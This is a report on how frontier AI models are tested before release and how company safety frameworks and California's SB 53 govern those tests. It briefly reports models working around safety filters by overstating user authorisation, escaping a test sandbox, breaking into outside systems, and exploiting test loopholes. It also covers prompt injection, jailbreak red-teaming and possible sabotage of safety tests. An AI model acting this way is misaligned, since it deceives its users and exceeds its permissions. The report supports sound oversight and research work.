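# Testing frontier AI models before release: what developers are expected to do, and how it compares with other high-liability industries

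## What happens to a frontier model before release, and who sets the expectations?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a chemistry experiment, and its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Governments, outside researchers and AI companies therefore expect the developer to find out, before release, what harm people could do with the model, whether its safeguards withstand attack, how it behaves when it acts on its own, and whether it can be contained during the tests. Laws usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, which the developer knows before testing begins.

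Companies wrote some of these expectations as internal policy, governments negotiated others, and legislators have begun to turn parts of both into law. As a result, the large developers follow broadly similar routines, though the details differ considerably.

### From the end of training to release

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes most of the steps that a frontier model now goes through.

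Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of material, in this case public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer wants. During training, engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given point, and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers need the helpful-only version because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could have done.

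Developers often give employees access to a new model before anyone else, a step called internal deployment. This carries its own risks because the model may be working close to the company's code and systems before testing is finished. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had tightened controls at this step through stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and a bad result can block internal use. Anthropic also conducts a review before internal deployment, which it discusses in its *Risk Report* (2026).

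Monitoring a model's internal use is also a way of testing it. Through such monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

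The next step is the capability evaluation, in which testers try to establish whether the model can do something dangerous. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. For part of its biology testing, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the finished model's scores.

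The company compares the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks) calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic had no comparable number for CB-2, but concluded that the model fell short because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

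Once the developer has decided how dangerous the model could be, it has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse or harm, such as a trained refusal, a classifier (a program that screens conversations and blocks some of them) or a restriction on who gets access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic concedes that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests because the safety margin is wide.

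Red-teaming is an attack on a model or its safeguards, by people or programs, to find failures before others do. Much of it is a search for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers fix what the attackers find and then attack again. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That is reassuring, but how much so depends on how long and how cleverly people looked. In biology, however, "expert red-teaming" means that specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help, which makes it a capability evaluation.

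Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations, but it also gave outside evaluators a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. It uses their input in its risk assessments and launch decision. One evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside evaluators of its 2025 model o3.

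The company decides whether to release a model. Anthropic bases its final risk determination on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The decision is seldom a plain yes or no. A developer can release a model with heavier safeguards, restrict it to certain customers, or begin with a limited preview and keep testing during it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.6 family. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards.

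The role of judgement in such decisions is contentious. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the November successors to the 5.1 pair, calls the marginal assessments "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then people decide whether a threshold has been crossed. He also thinks the decisions are mostly good. In this case he accepted Anthropic's conclusion on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but disputed its conclusion on automated research.

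Developers release a model with a system card, which reports its tests, their results and the safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. System cards have grown long. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Because Anthropic publishes the card alongside the release, most outside readers can check the evidence only after the company has acted on it.

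The whole sequence moves fast. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), their successors on 9 November. Mythos 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so the last of its training and all testing of the finished model had to fit into about three months at most.

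Google may have spent two weeks or more testing each model, since teams work in parallel and can test snapshots during training. But the pace of releases limits which tests are practical. An uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help, takes time and requires recruiting participants, and Anthropic may leave such trials out for models that do not push the frontier. It relies on comparison instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the point that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This approach is sensible as long as the earlier assessment was right.

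### Why agents need tests of their own

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software, so its mistakes can include deleting files or sending messages. It also works with credentials, the passwords and permissions that a user has lent it, so it makes those mistakes in the user's name. It can also harm third parties who never chose to use the model, such as the owner of a server that the agent happens to reach.

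Testers therefore have to look at an agent's conduct over a whole task, because each step may look innocent on its own. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked whether the model would refuse malicious tasks when writing code as an agent and when operating a computer. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. This attack achieves little against a chatbot with no tools, but it could be serious against an agent with access to someone's mailbox. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browsing separately, which makes sense because an agent encounters hostile text in a different form in each.

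Some of these tests are still immature. In one, Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run an influence campaign, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign targeted simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for it to distinguish between them.

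An agent can also do harm during the test. Testers usually run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching anything else. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In more serious incidents during other tests in 2026, models had broken into real outside systems. After the disclosures about its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

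### Four sources of expectation

When people say a developer is "supposed to" test something, they may mean that a company policy, a voluntary pledge, an agreement with a government or a statute calls for it. The consequences for a developer that falls short differ greatly among the four.

A safety framework is a policy that the company itself writes, interprets and can change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and found that all twelve include provisions for updates, nine include capability thresholds, and only seven include a commitment to full elicitation. Companies have good reason to revise their policies, because the science is young and fixed rules would become outdated. But a company under commercial pressure can also use a revision to weaken a commitment that has become inconvenient.

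At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily and publicly pledged to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not yet published one. The only penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment, which evidently wasn't enough to make some companies comply.

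Agreements with governments are more specific. OpenAI has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and with CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, as a continuing programme rather than for a single launch. Government testers like these bring national security expertise that few companies have. The arrangement depends on cooperation and quick feedback between the two technical teams, which makes it quite unlike a licensing regime.

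Only a statute binds a developer that would rather not take part. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the content, but the law requires it to follow what it publishes. A threshold that a company once set voluntarily can therefore become one the state may enforce, which may also tempt a cautious legal department to promise less.

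The European Union's AI Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice that spells out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories agree, among other things, to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules, so one round of tests on Mythos 5.1 served the company's own policy and both legal regimes.

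### From the first policies to the events of 2026

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Under such a policy, if a model shows a given dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place before going further. The Seoul commitments spread the idea from a few laboratories to much of the industry. The first laws aimed specifically at frontier models came in 2025, with Senate Bill 53 in California and a separate act in New York, and the EU completed its Code of Practice the same year. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were making parts of it compulsory. They also warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

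The arrangement came under strain in 2026 because the break-ins showed that a test could itself cause harm and because the US government intervened over particular models. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a federal export-control directive, as Bike4Mind recorded at the time. By 2 July, Fable 5 was back with new guardrails and limited access, and *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) described a mixed reception among developers.

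## What do companies' safety frameworks promise, and how do results decide a release?

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a risk, sets a capability threshold for it and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards, and if it can't apply them, it stops. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. Companies like it because it requires little of them until a dangerous ability appears. It also appeals to outsiders, who can check, at least in principle, whether the company kept its promises.

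For example, once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, the company applies what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model had passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

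### The three main frameworks

Most of the industry's vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
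| Name of threshold | Capability threshold | High, Critical | Critical Capability Level |
| Timing of assessment | Risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Before release of each frontier model, and for major new agents | Repeated tests, with an alert level meant to give warning before the next round |
| Final approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
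| Internal use | Covered if the model adds significant misalignment or automation risk | Covered for major new agents, and for any model at Critical | Covered for large-scale use at advanced research thresholds |

The frameworks overlap considerably, but companies can set very different thresholds for the same risk. Automated AI research is one example. Companies worry that a model able to do their researchers' work might help build a stronger successor, which would then build another, faster than anyone could test them.

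Anthropic treats this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, their effective computing power grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine).

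OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained period in which a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Its High level, which is much lower, requires a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's top level is therefore set at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's only threshold for research is set at a twofold one. Anthropic previously had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer included that threshold. The company still publishes assessments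 of the misalignment risks that the old threshold would have obliged it to address, and it concedes that earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible.

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of its three risks. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at Critical could open new routes. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development, when only employees have access to it.

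That difference mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Roughly speaking, a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule this out only the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. The announcement was unusually prompt, since outsiders normally learn of a threshold decision from a system card on the day of release.

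In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The new framework contains risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked risks in 2025, but legal requirements have led it to cover a form of persuasion again, as harmful manipulation.

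Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures. In September 2025 it added a level for manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation, although the company tests for it elsewhere.

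The April 2026 revision merged misalignment and automated research into one risk area and raised the security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but called its governance section thin, because Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism applies to all three companies to some extent. In each, the people who approve a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

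Anthropic's written policy goes furthest in specifying who else is involved in these decisions. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. If they justify a decision largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These checks are useful against careless or dishonest decisions but weaker against a mistake that everyone in the company shares.

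### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta first describes catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta keeps it in-house until it has reduced the risk. A model that offers the same help as a rival's existing product would not meet the "uniquely enable" definition, however dangerous that help might be.

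xAI took an unusual approach in August 2025 by committing itself to numbers. It undertook to release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a benchmark of honesty under pressure. An outsider with the same questions could check these figures, which is more than one can say for "significantly help". But they measure how often a model refuses or lies in one set of tests and reveal little about what it could do once someone had got around the refusals. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would also pass.

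None of the twelve published policies that METR counted came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It contains "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, but it is a non-binding proposal to the industry.

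The leading Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. This makes the decision before release more important, because the developer cannot later add a classifier or withdraw access, as it could if it hosted the model itself. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

### Why internal use became a policy question

The early frameworks concentrated on release, which made sense when the main fear was that outsiders would misuse a chatbot. That focus is less suited to the risks of misalignment and automated research. A model used inside an AI company may write the code that trains its successor and help run the tests used to judge whether the successor is safe. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first in AI companies, because a model there could tamper with both the training and the test results, even if it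 is never released to the public.

All three companies have therefore extended their frameworks to internal use, but only for some models. At Anthropic, a risk report must cover an internal model if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of earlier models. This includes at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model meets this description, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days begin only when the company makes that decision, so staff could be using a considerably stronger model for a month or more before anyone outside hears of it.

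Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework gave prominence to misalignment during internal use. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but called the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

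In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to require risk assessments for internal training runs as well as for commercial releases.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability before it had adequate protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company retained that promise through several revisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, it still pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

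Anthropic had already loosened some of the surrounding rules. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months and for a safety margin, a factor of six in effective computing power, so that the company would have warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late, left out some basic elicitation techniques and not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the three-month deadline produced rushed tests, and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that the science could not support one. Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic was still relaxing requirements that it had failed to meet.

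The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It sees a collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

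Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with three that depend on competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses its automated research threshold, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures, it will match them and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. The promises don't cover the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to.

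OpenAI had added its own clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed the clause to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had also warned, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

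Critics reply that such a promise fails when it is most needed. An if-then commitment is valuable because the company accepts the restriction before it has a finished model and impatient customers. An exception for competition lets the company reconsider once it has both, and in a crowded market it can nearly always find a rival with weaker safeguards. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on version 3.0, describes the change as a move away from the unilateral hard stop that had made Anthropic's policy stand out. If every developer reasons this way, none will stop, because each can point to the others.

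I would not dismiss the companies' argument, however.

An absolute promise does not help the public if the company would break it under pressure, and one developer's pause would achieve little if the others simply took its place. Anthropic repeated this argument in June 2026 when it called for a coordinated pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarises its view that stopping alone would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. The weak point is verification, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions about competitors apply.

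On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Accounts differ on what the announced six-week delay covers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, ties it to the release of the latest model, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Both report that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

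In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development. He still calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Among other measures, he proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

Critics remain unconvinced. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Investors seemed untroubled, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.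 One morning's trading proves little, but it counts somewhat against the idea that a company can't afford to wait.

### From lists of safeguards to safety cases

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level of capability required. The company found such lists too rigid for future models, and in its rewrite it instead asks whether a developer can make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This approach resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

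A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that releasing a model to the public will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. The developer breaks this into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, citing capability evaluations. If the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using that ability, citing red-teaming, and that thieves cannot steal the weights and remove the safeguards. It should also list its assumptions, such as how skilled an attacker would be. A reviewer can then challenge each step, and the argument fails if an essential step does not hold.

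A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model may pass a simple threshold test because nobody found anything alarming, but in a safety case that result counts only if the developer can show that its tests would have found the danger.

Anthropic expects the first safety cases for misalignment to be simple and to rest mainly on what models can't do. As models improve, that argument will stop working, and developers will need evidence that their monitoring would catch sabotage or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that stage, in case a model has manipulated the results.

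The drawback is that someone has to decide whether an argument is strong enough, and for now each developer mostly decides this for itself. Anthropic recognises that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge.

Anthropic has kept some concrete targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers, compared the system with its reward programme for outside researchers, and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It is easier to check whether a goal like this has been met than whether an argument is strong, though Anthropic also judged the result itself.

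### How Anthropic decided to release Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

In the release of 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic had to compare one new model, somewhat more capable than the last, with each of the company's thresholds.

There was little doubt about CB-1, because the company already treated the weaker Mythos 5.1 as having that level of ability and so had the protections in place. CB-2, which covers new kinds of weapon, was harder to judge. There are perhaps a few hundred of the experts whom a model would have to replace, and the policy covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

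Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. In the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take people 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

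Mowshowitz accepts that conclusion but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have led to a different one. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and that there will be a sudden jump. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. The feasibility scores of 3 out of 10, for example, are reassuring, but Anthropic would have a stronger case if it had announced beforehand whether a 5 or a 7 would count as crossing the threshold.

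He challenges the decision on automated research by citing METR's estimate, only days old at the time, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This looks very close to the company's threshold of a doubling, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic had clarified in July that faster research with AI tools would not cross the threshold if overall progress remained steady, for instance because other sources of progress had slowed. On that reading, the company can acknowledge a large speed-up and still conclude that the threshold has not been crossed. This is coherent, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the research before the policy requires its strongest protections.

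On misalignment, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk at "low".

These judgements only partly explain why the model came out in two versions. The restrictions on biology fit the policy, which calls for classifiers with exemptions for trusted users. But none of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, and the restrictions on cybersecurity have a different history. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in its capabilities, and gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. In June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions, Fable and Mythos, and gave the Mythos version only to a small number of trusted partners.

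By November Anthropic had widened access again, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The skills that let a model attack a network also help people defend it, and having two versions lets Anthropic offer those skills to defenders without offering them to everyone. The arrangement relies on classifiers to block misuse of Fable and on vetting to keep Mythos from people who would misuse it. Three weeks after the release, Anthropic judged that its classifiers were not ready for the next models.

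### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 criteria, drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

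Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had thought of. The science may not yet support such numbers, as some developers would argue, but the 52% figure is hard to explain away because it requires only what at least one other AI company had already put in writing.

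The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, covers six areas, only one of which is the safety framework. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, assessing conduct as well as documents, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

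SaferAI's criteria are detailed enough for others to repeat the grading, but a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignores. The Institute's panel can consider broken promises, though its letter grades depend more on the experts' opinions. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, and the Institute published a newer edition of its index that summer.

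## What does the law require before release?

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier models, but none requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before release. The two state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on the results. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to evaluate their models, and since August 2026 European officials have been able to check that work and impose fines. SaferAI's low marks for the published frameworks matter legally because the framework is most of what the state laws enforce.

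### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) called it probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. But it is much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, and SB 53 requires neither. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

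California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any developer that has used, or has begun a training run meant to use, more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train a general-purpose model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

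The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

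A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting the model's weights and managing the risks of internal use. But the law does not specify where a threshold should lie, which tests to run or how much outside assessment is enough. Two companies could therefore test similar models quite differently and both comply. A company breaks the law if it departs from what it has published.

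The company can also change its published framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not prohibit the new version from being weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, and the state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the main policy.

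A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

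Giving a model to employees, or to outsiders who are mainly evaluating it, does not count as deployment and so does not trigger the report. For internal use, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

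Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its risks. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic information, but this penalty does not apply to them.

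SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so the attorney general depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. The law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

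### New York's RAISE Act

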